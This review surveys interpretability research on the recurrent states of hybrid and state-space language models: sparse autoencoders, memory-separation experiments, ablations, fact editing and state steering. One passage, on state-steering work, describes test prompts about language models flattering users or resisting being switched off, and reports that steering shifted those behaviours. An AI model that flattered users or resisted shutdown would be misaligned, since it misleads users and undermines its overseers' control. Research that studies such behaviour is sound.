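Young ran 5,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens each through Qwen3.5-0.8B and trained a separate autoencoder for each head he studied. Each autoencoder had 2,048 parts and used about 32 at a time to reconstruct the difference between a state and the average state. Restricting the parts to outer products raised the reconstruction error by 8% in layer 1, 4% in layer 9 and 75% in layer 17, compared with unrestricted parts.

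### What the parts look like

Young examined head 4 of layer 9 most closely. Only 316 of its 2,048 parts were ever active on validation texts. Another way of enforcing sparsity left only 16 parts unused, but describing each state then took about 1,142 parts, which is hardly sparse.

Young measured the cosine similarity between each of the 316 parts and the model's own write at the tokens where the part was active. The parts fell into two groups, with 222 aligned parts at about 0.26 and 94 unaligned parts near zero. A similarity of 0.26 is far above chance in a space this large, but such a part can account for only about 7% of the write's squared size.

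Young describes three aligned parts in detail:

- The delimiter part is active at punctuation next to the numbers in a list, and on 5.24% of all tokens in the validation texts.
- The proper-noun part is active on fragments of names that the text has just introduced.
- The factual-span part is active where a text continues a factual statement.

These labels come from the passages in which each part was most active, the same kind of evidence as the coloured text of Karpathy and colleagues. Young also looked for heads elsewhere in the model that read each part, and found some that responded 5 to 7.5 times as strongly as usual. For the proper-noun part, the head with the strongest response is in layer 5, which comes before layer 9 and receives nothing from its state. That head must therefore be responding to the same text rather than reading the part.

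The individual parts also depend on chance. When Young repeated the training with different random seeds, the sizes of the two groups stayed similar, but fewer than 1% of the parts reappeared with a similarity above 0.9. The delimiter part is therefore one of many possible components that help reconstruct these states, and another run would probably not produce it.

### Replacing the model's own write

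The main experiment tests whether a part can stand in for a write. At a token where the autoencoder is active, Young takes the part with the largest coefficient a and changes the state to

S_new = Sₜ − βₜ kₜ vₜᵀ + a p rᵀ

where p is the part's key side and r its value side. The rest of the delta-rule update, which removes old content under the current key, stays in place. The model then continues from the new state, and the KL divergence measures how much its prediction changes. For comparison, Young also deleted the write without replacing it, and replaced it with a random part that had the same coefficient.

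The table gives the median KL divergence at head 4 of three layers:

| Layer | Positions | Learned part | Deletion | Random part | Learned part better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 | 93.9% |
| 9 | 1,851 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 | 91.2% |
| 17 | 1,500 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 | 92.3% |

Over all 4,851 positions, the learned part did better than deletion 92.4% of the time. Fifteen of the 16 heads in layer 9 had active parts, and the rate for those heads ranged from 82.6% to 93.2%, so head 4 was not an unusually favourable choice.

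Young summarises the medians for the learned part, deletion and the random part as a ratio of 1:2.70:4.90. That fits layer 9 but not the other two layers, where deletion was only about 1.4 times as bad as the learned part. At the median position overall, deletion was 1.55 times as bad.

Inserting a learned part therefore usually worked better than deletion, but the part was not a faithful copy. In layer 9, inserting a typical aligned part still changed the model's most likely next token in 42.3% of cases, compared with 70.0% after deletion.

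The parts' resemblance to the model's writes also probably doesn't explain their success. Aligned parts beat deletion 91.4% of the time and unaligned parts 89.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Parts with a negative similarity to the write beat deletion 91.5% of the time. Young also tried an ordinary autoencoder with unrestricted parts. He took the strongest outer product in its reconstruction of the whole state, scaled it to the size of the write and inserted it. This beat deletion at 91.36% of the positions in layer 9, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE.

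One possible explanation is that a single direction dominates the states of this head. Adding more of that direction may do less harm than leaving the write out, regardless of what the write contained. Inserting the state's strongest direction without an autoencoder would test this.

Alignment did matter when Young enlarged the parts. When he scaled one unaligned part up to the full size of the model's write, it changed the predictions about 13 times as much as deletion did. Aligned parts of the same size still did better than deletion.

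The size of the effects is uncertain, and the order of the three conditions is better supported than any of the absolute numbers. In 20 other texts, deleting every write at which an aligned part was active raised the loss by only 0.005 bits per token, which lowers the probability of the correct token by about 0.35%. Random writes of the same size raised it by 0.226 bits. An increase of only 0.005 bits is hard to reconcile with a median KL divergence of 1.09 for deleting a single write in the same head. Elsewhere, the paper reports medians of 0.0004 to 0.0007 for aligned parts in this head and does not explain why these are so much smaller.

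### From a part to a logit

Young also derives a formula for how a part in the state changes the logit of a given token later in the text. With the output projection included, it is

change in logit ≈ a · G · (p · q) · (W_O r · u)

The coefficient a is the amount of the part in the state. G is the share of it that remains at the later token, roughly the product of the gates in between. The dot product p · q measures how well the part's key side matches the later query. In the last factor, the matrix W_O maps the value side r, which the read returns, into the residual stream. The dot product of the result with u, the token's unembedding vector, measures how strongly r promotes that token.

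For example, suppose a is 1 and the gates stay at 0.99 for 20 tokens, so G is 0.82. If p · q is 0.5 and the last factor is 2, the logit rises by 0.82, which multiplies the token's odds by about 2.3.

The formula ignores the corrections that later delta-rule updates make, which is reasonable only if later keys are nearly at right angles to p. It also ignores what the layers above do to the result. In the short form in the main text, Young leaves out W_O and multiplies r directly by u, although the two vectors have different lengths. His appendix derives the full path from the head to the logits and then folds the effect of the later layers into G. (The short form also calls the value side **v** and the key side **w**, contrary to the order in which the paper introduces them.)

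Young reports a median R² of 0.98 for this formula. R² is the share of the variance in the measured changes that the formula explains. It is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than always predicting the average, and negative if they are worse. Young says in the main text that the formula has no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, G was fitted to the measurements, with one number for each combination of text, part and token. Fitting that many numbers makes a high R² far easier to reach. The formula also fits well only for the tokens whose logits change most, and R² falls to about 0.05 for the token ranked 50th.

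A separate test, with directions computed for chosen tokens, gave much weaker results. In 84.6% of 2,000 single-write trials, the formula correctly predicted whether the token's logit would rise or fall. But the predicted sizes of the changes had a correlation of only 0.16 with the measured changes and an R² of −0.06.

### Steering the text

Young also used the formula to try to make the model produce a chosen token. For a given length of r, the last factor is largest when r points in the direction of W_Oᵀu, so he wrote that direction into the state of head 4 in layer 9. He did this at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes, and let the model generate 20 tokens.

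He chose tokens from four groups. For tokens that the model initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th, the share of continuations containing the token rose from 33.3% to 100%. These 300 trials used only 30 prompts, with several positions and tokens for each. Tokens in the other three groups did not fit the context. They moved up thousands of places in the ranking, but none appeared in the text. Doubling the size of the write again reduced the success rate over all groups from 25.0% to 16.7%.

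The experiment shows that writing to one head can change the model's output. It provides no evidence about the parts the autoencoder learned, because the direction comes from the model's weights, not the autoencoder.

Two other experiments did use learned parts. In the first, Young chose a part that favours the token "space" and deleted the model's write to its state at 150 positions where the part was active. The token's probability fell by a median of about 11%. But the token had ranked around 68,000th before the deletion, so the change would almost never affect the text.

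The second experiment used Qwen3.5-4B. Young amplified the parts in layer 9 that were most active at the ends of sentences, and the number of line breaks per 400 tokens fell from 16.8 to 11.2. He picked this strength after seeing results for four, though the effect remains significant after correcting for this. At twice that strength, the model wrote 13.4 line breaks when he amplified the chosen parts and 19.0 when he amplified random ones, so the choice of parts mattered. Amplifying parts for proper nouns in layer 12 had no effect on the share of capitalised words.

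### Larger models and other designs

Young repeated the replacement test on several models, with one head from each. The similarity in the table is the median between aligned parts and the model's own writes:

| Model | Positions | Similarity | Better than deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, layer 9 | 1,851 | 0.26 | 91.2% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 2,500 | 0.06 | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 600 | 0.15 | 48% |
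| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 6,591 | 0.18 | 45.3% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 395 | 0.997 | 48.3% |

On three of the five models, the learned parts did no better than deletion. DeltaNet was one of the three, even though its parts matched its writes almost perfectly. Mamba-2's parts beat deletion despite having little in common with its writes. Young attributes DeltaNet's result to the lack of decay in its state, which means the strongest direction combines all earlier writes and reveals little about the latest one. For Qwen3.5-4B, he blames the training objective, since an autoencoder can reconstruct states accurately without learning parts that resemble writes. He suggests adding that resemblance to the objective.

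The logit formula also failed on Qwen3.5-4B and Mamba-2, with a slightly negative R² on both. The steering method had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials.

Young attributes some of the differences between models to the form of their writes. He separates Gated DeltaNet and DeltaNet, which write outer products, from Mamba-2 and gated linear attention (GLA), which he classes as having diagonal states. But Mamba-2 and GLA also write outer products, as Yang and colleagues describe. Only their decay is diagonal, meaning that it rescales the key channels without mixing them. The rank of the write therefore cannot explain why the parts align less well with Mamba-2's writes than with Gated DeltaNet's. The models also differ in size, training data and the layer Young tested.

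### Decomposing the layers around the state

Other researchers avoid the matrix and decompose the vectors that enter or leave a layer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba and on transformers and found that most features were similar in the two. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) also works with layer activations, mainly in a 130-million-parameter Mamba.

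Wang and colleagues also observed that in Mamba, information about a token enters the state at the next position. This matters for labelling writes. If Qwen's recurrent layers behave similarly, a part that is active at the punctuation after a list number may store the number rather than the punctuation.

A transcoder goes further than an autoencoder by learning to imitate a layer's computation, producing the layer's output from its input with a small number of active features. *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* applies transcoders to whole Mamba blocks in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. After "I'm so", the model predicts words such as "excited". If the text first mentions eating toast for breakfast, the model predicts "hungry", and feature 3498 in layer 1 becomes active. Artificially activating this feature after "I'm so", without the mention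 of toast, also made "hungry" the top prediction. In other stories, activating it made the characters cook or eat.

To trace where the feature comes from, the study uses the fact that Mamba's recurrence is linear once its gates are known. For one channel, the weight with which an earlier token s contributes to the output at token t is

Cₜ · (product of the decays between s and t) · B̄ₛ

The word "eat" made the largest contribution to the hunger feature, through channel 920 of the first layer. This links a readable feature to the token that caused it without decomposing the state in between. The calculation treats the convolution and the output gate as simple rescaling, which the study calls a crude approximation.

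The transcoder receives only the current token's vector, so it cannot reproduce what the same block retrieves from its state. In this example, the first layer had already carried information about "eat" to the last token, where the next layer's transcoder could detect it. This method would miss a fact that is still in the state because no query has retrieved it.

### How many directions a state uses

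A head would be easier to decompose if its state used only a few directions. Nazari and Rusch found low effective ranks in trained models. They also show that the rank of a state cannot exceed the number of linearly independent keys or values written to it. If a head's keys all lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, its state has rank at most 20, however long the text is.

Other measurements seem to conflict with this. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3-Next, a hybrid with 128-dimensional heads. About half of its recurrent heads had low-rank states, while the ranks of the others grew towards the maximum of 128. Each head stayed in the same group whether the text was prose, program code or mathematical papers.

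Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of rank. Suppose a state has one singular value of 1 and 127 of 0.01. Sun and colleagues count every singular value above one ten-thousandth of the largest, which gives a rank of 128. Nazari and Rusch use an effective rank that depends on the squares of the singular values, which gives 1.01. Both numbers are correct, because the state has content in every direction but nearly all of its squared size is in one.

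Size is also a poor guide to importance. Sun and colleagues report that the model's reasoning depends on the low-rank heads, while many of the high-rank heads are redundant. Removing redundant heads reduced cache memory by 38.9% and largely preserved accuracy.

Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *SPARE*, tested how much a model loses when its states keep only their main directions. They used a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and 192 heads, each with a state of 256 by 256 numbers. In most heads, far fewer than 256 directions accounted for 95% of the state's squared size. For each head, they chose a fixed set of directions that covered its keys well, and then let the model read and write only within those. Nazari and Rusch's method instead removes individual key channels. The retrieval test in the table has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%:

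| Version of the model | Size of all states | Retrieval | Average of three reading tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 MiB | 70.5% | 41.0% |
| Main directions | 12 MiB | 60.4% | 32.4% |
| Selected channels | 12 MiB | 33.2% | 29.0% |
| Main directions | 6 MiB | 56.8% | 26.4% |
| Selected channels | 6 MiB | 23.4% | 16.8% |

At a quarter of the original size, the version that kept the main directions retained most of the retrieval accuracy, while the version that kept selected channels did little better than guessing. The content evidently lies along combinations of channels, as expected if no single entry of the state has a special role. But the lost accuracy shows that the weaker directions also carry information the model uses.

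A small set of directions limits where the writes can lie, but it does not by itself provide meaningful parts.

How much a smaller state hurts performance also depends on the rest of the model. In Nazari and Rusch's tests, purely recurrent models had trouble recalling details from far back in a text. The hybrid Qwen3.5-9B could still retrieve such details with reduced states, possibly because of its attention layers.

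## What does the state contribute when a model also has attention?

A snapshot of a hybrid model's recurrent states leaves out the model's other memory of the text, the KV cache. Experiments that separate the two memories suggest that they are not divided into a cache for distant text and a state for recent text.

### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test called split-prefill. The model first processes a context, and the researchers save its KV cache and its recurrent state (together with the convolution state). They then ask a question and let the model use both memories, only the KV cache or only the recurrent state. The model processes the question normally each time, so any difference in its answers comes from what it has kept of the context.

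They used four tasks:

- **Dictionary:** the context lists 15 to 30 pairs, and the question asks for the value under one key.
- **List position:** the context is a list of 4 to 10 items, and the question asks for the item at a given position.
- **Language:** the context tells the model to answer only in a certain language, and an ordinary question in English follows.
- **Persona:** the context describes a character such as a pirate, and another language model judges whether the answer to a neutral question is in character.

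| Model | Task | Both memories | State only | KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Dictionary | 100% | 0% | 89% |
| | List position | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| | Language | 97% | 70% | 1% |
| | Persona | 69% | 49% | 14% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Dictionary | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| | List position | 96% | 0% | 83% |
| | Language | 94% | 79% | 1% |
| | Persona | 71% | 28% | 6% |

With the state alone, neither model gave a single correct answer in 600 attempts at either lookup task. Capacity is an unlikely reason, since some of the lists had only four items. Naming any item from the list at random would have been right at least 10% of the time, so the models did not even do that. (The scoring counted only the first word of an answer, so a correct item later in a sentence would have counted as wrong. The same rule applied to the cache.)

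A software fault could produce the same zeros. Many public implementations silently ignore a restored recurrent state if the question is fed in as one block of several tokens. Afendulev and colleagues found this fault in one model, where restoring the state changed no logits. When they fed in the question one token at a time, the largest logit change was 12.1. They checked every model for this fault. The language results are also evidence against it, because a model without its state would have had no information about which language to use.

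Seven other hybrids, including Kimi Linear, also failed the lookup tasks with the state alone, except that Falcon-H1-34B scored 2% on list positions. The state's advantage over the cache on the persona and the language instruction was less consistent across models. The persona survived slightly better with the cache alone than with the state alone in Falcon-H1-7B (29% against 25%), and much better in Falcon-H1-34B (33% against 18%). Falcon-H1-34B followed the language instruction 41% of the time with the state alone and 25% with the cache alone, a much smaller gap than in the table.

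### Naming a language and speaking it

In one example, the context is "Answer only in French" and the user then writes "Hello, how are you?" The model replies "Hello!" when it has only the cache and "Bonjour!" when it has only the state. When asked which language it should use, it answers "French" with only the cache and "Français" with only the state, so with the cache alone it can report the instruction but doesn't follow it.

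Afendulev and colleagues asked this second question for 20 languages, and the averages are less clear-cut than the example. With the cache alone, Qwen3.5-4B gave the language's English name 50% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B did so 90% of the time. With the state alone, both Qwen models gave the language's name in that language 95% of the time, but Falcon-H1-3B did so only 10% of the time.

"Français" is also a correct answer to a question about the context, so the state lets Qwen report at least one specific detail from it. The state may work well for an instruction about language, which applies to every word the model writes, but not for a dictionary value, which matters only when someone asks about its key.

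### Combining the memories of two contexts

The second intervention is a state swap. Afendulev and colleagues wrote pairs of contexts, each with its own dictionary and language instruction. They combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from the other, then asked the model for a dictionary value. This tests which context determines the value and which determines the language, for example when the first asks for French and the second for German.

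The value came from the cache's context and the language from the state's context in every trial on Qwen3.5-4B and in at least 99% of trials on Falcon-H1-3B. When the cache and state came from the same context, the models did about equally well. On the larger Falcon models, the value still came from the cache's context in every trial, but the language came from the state's context in only 87% to 89% of trials at 7 billion parameters and about 72% at 34 billion.

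This agrees with the transplants of Fu and colleagues, which changed the model's response to a command while leaving the cache in place. The relevant layers also seem to match. In Fu and colleagues' test on Qwen3.5-2B, the last six recurrent layers accounted for nearly the whole shift. When Afendulev and colleagues kept only the states of the lower half of the recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-4B, the model could still look up information from the full cache but did not keep the language or persona.

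### Remembering words that were never there

To find out what the state does retain of a list, Afendulev and colleagues borrowed two tests from the psychology of memory. In the first, the list contains words such as "bed", "pillow", "dream" and "snore", and the question is whether the exact word "sleep" was in it. People often remember such a word although it never appeared. In the second, the list includes "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the question is about "sunlight". The table shows how often the models answered yes:

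| Word in the question | Qwen3.5-4B, state | Qwen3.5-4B, cache | Falcon-H1-3B, state | Falcon-H1-3B, cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First test* | | | | |
| Absent but related ("sleep") | 87% | 0% | 45% | 5% |
| Absent and unrelated | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Present | 98% | 71% | 72% | 71% |
| *Second test* | | | | |
| Absent, both parts present ("sunlight") | 32% | 0% | 15% | 1% |
| Absent, only first part present | 18% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
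| Absent, only second part present | 5% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Absent and unrelated | 10% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Present | 53% | 79% | 30% | 65% |

With both memories, the models almost never made these mistakes. The control with unrelated words shows that a model with only its state does not answer yes to everything. The state evidently gives Qwen much more information about the list's topic than about whether a particular word was on it.

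The way a linear layer reads its state could produce this error. If the query for "sleep" matched the keys of nine related words by 0.2 each, the matches would add up to 1.8, more than the 1 from a single exact match. If the stored values also shared a component that marks a word as having been in the list, the layer would return more of that component for "sleep" than for a word that was in the list. Nobody has tested this explanation in these models.

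The evidence from "sunlight" is weaker. Lists containing both parts of a compound produced more false answers than lists containing only one, and Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state keeps the parts of words but loses how they belong together. But a single part still produced false answers 18% of the time, and with the state alone Qwen recognised compounds that were in the list only about half the time. In Qwen3.5-27B the effect disappeared, with false answers 52% of the time for both parts together and 50% and 52% for the individual parts. That model also accepted words like "sleep" 29% of the time, whether it used the state or the cache.

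### A model in an unnatural condition

During training, a hybrid model never has a full recurrent state and an empty KV cache. Its failure at a lookup might therefore be a reaction to this unfamiliar combination, in which case it would be weak evidence of what the state contains. Afendulev and colleagues raise this objection and reply that in the swap, both memories are full and come from ordinary contexts, and the division of labour is the same.

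The reply is convincing for language, because the cache contained a clear instruction to use one language and the state still made the smaller models use the other. It is less convincing for lookups. The cache in a swap always contains a complete answer, so the swap cannot show what the model would retrieve from the state if the cache had none. The swap could also hide a small contribution from the state. Suppose the cache puts its value 5 logits ahead and the state adds 1 logit to the other value. The model still gives the cache's value every time, so a score that records only the answer shows no effect of the state.

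Swapping the memories also pairs the cache of one context with the state of another. This never happens in normal use, because the keys and values in the cache depend on the output of the recurrent layers below.

### Removing whole components

A cruder method is to switch off all the recurrent layers or all the attention layers. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, did this in two small hybrids and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

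| Model | Intact | Without recurrent part | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |

Removing the recurrent layers from Qwen multiplied its perplexity by about 35,200, compared with 82 for removing attention. In Falcon, the factors were 53 and 3.2. The Qwen comparison is uneven because Qwen has 18 recurrent layers and only 6 attention layers, and removing a layer also removed its feed-forward part. Without its recurrent layers, Qwen had a perplexity of 268,337, which is slightly worse than assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 250,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The model had stopped working altogether, so we can learn little from that number about what the missing layers did.

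The controls add to the doubt. Removing 18 layers at random gave an average perplexity of 1.7 million. Removing the attention layers was worse than removing six typical layers, which gave an average perplexity of about 350 in four of five random trials. The fifth trial also removed the first layer, and it accounts for almost all of the five-trial average of 41,154, which makes the loss of the attention layers look mild.

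Falcon is the fairer test because every block contains both a recurrent path and an attention path, so Borobia and colleagues could silence one and keep the rest of the block. But silencing a path still changes how the model processes every token, including its immediate surroundings. The results show that the recurrent path matters a great deal for predicting ordinary text, but they don't show whether it matters as a memory.

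Benchmark accuracy did not distinguish well between the components. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options per question, both hybrids fell to about 25% or below when either component was removed. Removing random layers lowered average accuracy across five benchmarks about as much as removing either component did.

In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested whether three hybrids could find an item hidden in a long text. They let the models process the text normally and silenced the attention heads only while the models generated their answers. All three scored 0%, and repeating the text and question in the prompt did not help. The recurrent states came from a normal run, so a poorly built state cannot explain the failure. In Jamba, one of the three, keeping about 15% of the heads active was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. Without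 any attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, but about 42 points on MMLU. However, silencing heads puts the later layers in an unfamiliar condition, as split-prefill does.

### A lookup that attention does not perform

Replacing a state with one from a closely matched text disturbs the model less. Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, used short lists of facts, such as that a ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. To locate the ball, the model must first identify its owner, Alice, and then look up where she is. In the hybrids that alternate recurrent and attention layers, the recurrent layers carried the intermediate result (Alice) forward, and the attention layers did most of the second lookup.

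However, some recurrent layers come after the last attention layer, so attention can no longer help them. Just before the answer, Kale and colleagues replaced the states of these layers with states from a text in which Alice and Bob had exchanged places, so that Alice was in the kitchen. As a control, they used states from the same text without the exchange. They left everything else, including the KV cache, unchanged.

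In four of seven hybrids, the exchange raised the odds of "kitchen" over "garden", by a factor of 2.7 in Nemotron-H and by less in the others. Exchanging two places unrelated to the question changed the odds in Nemotron-H by a factor of only 1.06. When Kale and colleagues also rearranged the facts, the answer followed the person's name rather than the position in the list. These layers can therefore look up a fact in their own state.

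The top answer usually stayed the same, because attention had already put "garden" several logits ahead. When the researchers left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of stories in which Nemotron-H's top answer was the place stored in the state rose by 22 percentage points.

This contradicts the stronger claim of Afendulev and colleagues that the state does not work as an addressable memory at all. But the seven hybrids did not include Qwen3.5 or Falcon-H1. The effect is also fragile. In Nemotron-H it vanished when numbers replaced the places, and it appeared in a 9-billion-parameter Nemotron model but not in the 12-billion-parameter model NVIDIA derived it from.

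### Decodable facts and failed lookups

Fu and colleagues' classifiers could often identify a person's condition or secret word from a tiny sample of a hybrid's state, but Afendulev and colleagues' models could not look up one dictionary entry from the whole state. These results are compatible, partly because the classifiers chose among four known answers, while the models had to produce the right word out of their entire vocabulary.

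Suppose a model with only its state gives most of its probability to replies such as "I don't know" and 0.1% to each of four illnesses. If the state raises the correct illness to 0.3%, the model still never names it, but someone who compares the four probabilities will choose correctly every time.

Ramesh (2026), in *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention*, observed something similar in Kimi Linear. He hid the attention entries of one record in each of 40 texts, and the model no longer gave the recorded value in any of them. He then scored each run by the probability the model assigned to that value under three fixed questions, and paired every run that had a hidden record with every run that had never received the record. The run with the hidden record scored higher in 74% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The remaining signal may not come only from the recurrent state, since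 the cache entries of later tokens could also carry traces of the record.

A probe can also find a value that none of the model's own queries would retrieve. This may be common in hybrids, because if attention supplied the exact details throughout training, there was little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn queries that retrieve them.

The experiments also tested different kinds of content. Fu and colleagues decoded both facts and rules, but their transplant on Qwen tested only a rule for answering a command. Such a rule is closer to the language instruction, which Qwen can follow from its state, than to a dictionary entry. It is still unknown whether Qwen uses the condition or the secret word from its state. Wang and Reid made the hybrid Nemotron 3.5 say words injected into its state, but this doesn't settle the question because the model did not have to look up those words by a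 key.

The most direct test would be to train a probe on the states from the dictionary task and record the probability the model assigns to each listed value when it has only its state. Afendulev and colleagues left probing for later work. If the probe recovered the key-value pairs while the probabilities stayed flat, the model would be failing to read what it had stored. If the probe failed too, the state might have lost which value belonged to which key.

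### Why purely recurrent models may differ

Purely recurrent models can do some lookups without attention. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) describes two kinds of heads that share this work on multiple-choice questions. A gather head collects each answer option into one token, such as the line break after it. In a later layer, an aggregate head retrieves the relevant option. Both transformers and Mamba models develop these heads, but in Mamba models they focus less sharply and the work is spread over more of them. In versions cut down to the essential layers, the transformer Llama-3.1-8B kept 98% of its MMLU score with a single aggregate head, while Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to keep 86%.

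In hybrid models, attention performs most of the aggregate step. Disabling nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B reduced its MMLU score from 64.3% to 34.9%, even though all its recurrent layers still worked. Its average score on tasks that depend on general knowledge stayed at 70%.

When attention handles lookups, the recurrent state can also be smaller. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, converted a transformer into a hybrid by keeping the 2% of its attention heads most important for retrieval and training recurrent heads to replace the rest. The hybrid kept over 95% of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. They could then shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with limited loss, and suggest that large states often make up for missing attention.

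Training also affects how much a hybrid's state helps with lookups. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained hybrids whose attention layers could reach only a window of recent tokens, from 128 to 2,048 tokens long. On long texts, the models with the longest window lost the most accuracy in finding a hidden item. The researchers think that a long window lets attention handle most of the recall during training, so the recurrent layers get too little training in it. Switching at random between windows of 128 and 2,048 tokens during training improved recall from long texts and avoided the weakness on short texts that a fixed short window caused. Two hybrids with the same layers and equally large states can therefore differ in how well they retrieve distant details, and a hybrid trained differently may not share the failures of Qwen3.5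 and Falcon-H1.

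## Can a state be edited to change behaviour or remove an item?

An edit to a recurrent state affects only the session that continues from that state, because other conversations have their own states. Even within the session, the edit fades as the gates decay the state's contents, and later text can overwrite parts of the state, accidentally or deliberately. An edit to the model's weights changes how the model processes every text from then on. A user who asks an assistant to forget a mistaken diagnosis wants an edit to the state, since the model should still know what the illness is.

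### Editing a fact in the weights

Rank-one model editing, or ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value when it multiplies a key. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced it for transformers. To change a fact, ROME adds an outer product Δ to W such that

(W + Δ) k* ≈ v*

Here k* is the vector that reaches W at the last token of the subject's name, and v* is an output that makes the model give the new answer. For "Emmanuel Macron is the President of", the edit might replace France with England. If k* has length 1, the simplest choice is Δ = (v* − W k*) k*ᵀ, which has the same form as a delta-rule write of strength 1. ROME is also meant to keep other answers unchanged, so the model should still answer "the United States" for Joe Biden.

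Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, applied ROME to Mamba-2.8B. They tried editing three matrices in each layer, using 2,000 facts. All three gave good results in a range of early and middle layers, and the best was W_o, which maps a layer's output back into the residual stream. Their basic test required only that the new answer become more probable than the old one, which is easier than making the model output it. Two further tests checked whether the edit worked with rephrased prompts and whether it left similar subjects unchanged.

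Edits to W_o from about layer 43 of 64 onward carried over less well to rephrased prompts. Another experiment by Sen Sharma and colleagues suggests why. They replaced a token's input to the recurrent path with an average value, so the token could not pass its information to later tokens. Doing this to the subject's name in the earliest layers, or in layers 43 to 48, lowered the probability of the correct answer. The model apparently recalls the fact from its weights while it processes the name, and the recurrent path in those later layers then carries the fact to the end of the prompt. An edit to the weights therefore also changes what the model writes into its states in future sessions.

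ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. According to *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits.

### Adding the difference between two sets of prompts

State steering changes a model's behaviour for one session without touching the weights. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, adapted it from a method for the residual stream. They run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, average the states for each side, and add the difference to the state of a new conversation:

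S_new = S + m · (average state with the behaviour − average state without it)

The multiplier m, usually between −3 and 3, sets how strongly the edit pushes the model towards the behaviour. A negative value pushes the model away from it. Subtracting one average from the other cancels whatever the two sets of prompts have in common. For example, if the averages are (3, 2) and (1, 2), the difference is (2, 0).

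The prompts were multiple-choice questions about seven kinds of behaviour, such as flattering the user or resisting being switched off. The two prompts in each pair contained the same question but ended with opposite answers. In one example, the developers want to make the model use more slang and ask whether it consents. Paulo and colleagues tested a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters and an RWKV with 7 billion, after training both to chat. The peer-reviewed version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (2025), counts Mamba's convolution state as part of the state.

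The researchers first steered the residual stream. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba, compared with 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering hardly changed flattery or refusal in either model. These figures are somewhat generous, because for each multiplier they reported the layer with the largest effect.

Steering the state also changed the behaviour of both recurrent models. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering one alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects. In Mamba, adding the state edit slightly weakened the effect on resistance to being switched off. Paulo and colleagues suggest that steering the residual stream already changes the state, because the layers use the residual stream to compute what they write to the state. The results do not show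 that recurrent models are easier to steer than transformers, which Paulo and colleagues had expected because of the recurrent models' compact state.

State steering also changed how RWKV responded to "Tell me a story about dogs". This took only one pair of short instructions, such as "Use French." and "Write in English.", and the difference between their states was added once, at the last token before the response. With a multiplier of 0.5, the model wrote its story in French. The difference between "Write about hate." and "Write about love." produced a story about sullen, unwelcoming dogs. Too strong an edit can ruin the response. With a multiplier of 2, the difference between text-message style and novel style reduced the whole story to "U ok?"

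Editing the state is convenient because a single edit can affect a whole story, whereas steering the residual stream requires adding the vector at every generated token. But the edit may not persist in the state for the whole story, because once the first few words are in French, the model would probably continue in French anyway. The stories are selected examples, and Paulo and colleagues do not report how often such edits work.

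Young says his steering experiment, covered in the section on sparse autoencoders, is the first to his knowledge at the level of the cache in a state-space or hybrid recurrent layer. State steering is two years older and also edits the recurrent state, so his claim can hold only for the narrower kind of edit he makes. Young cites state steering, but groups it with work on layer outputs and "hidden-state offsets". In state steering, Paulo and colleagues add an average difference between prompts, which can be a matrix of any rank and requires contrasting examples. Young adds an outer product to one head at three positions, and calculates its direction from the model's weights to promote a chosen token.

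*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* describes a more recent method, which multiplies activations in a selected layer by 2 or 5 while the model runs, rather than editing a saved state. The paper reports an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba, the method selects 668 of 768 candidates, so it amplifies most of the layer.

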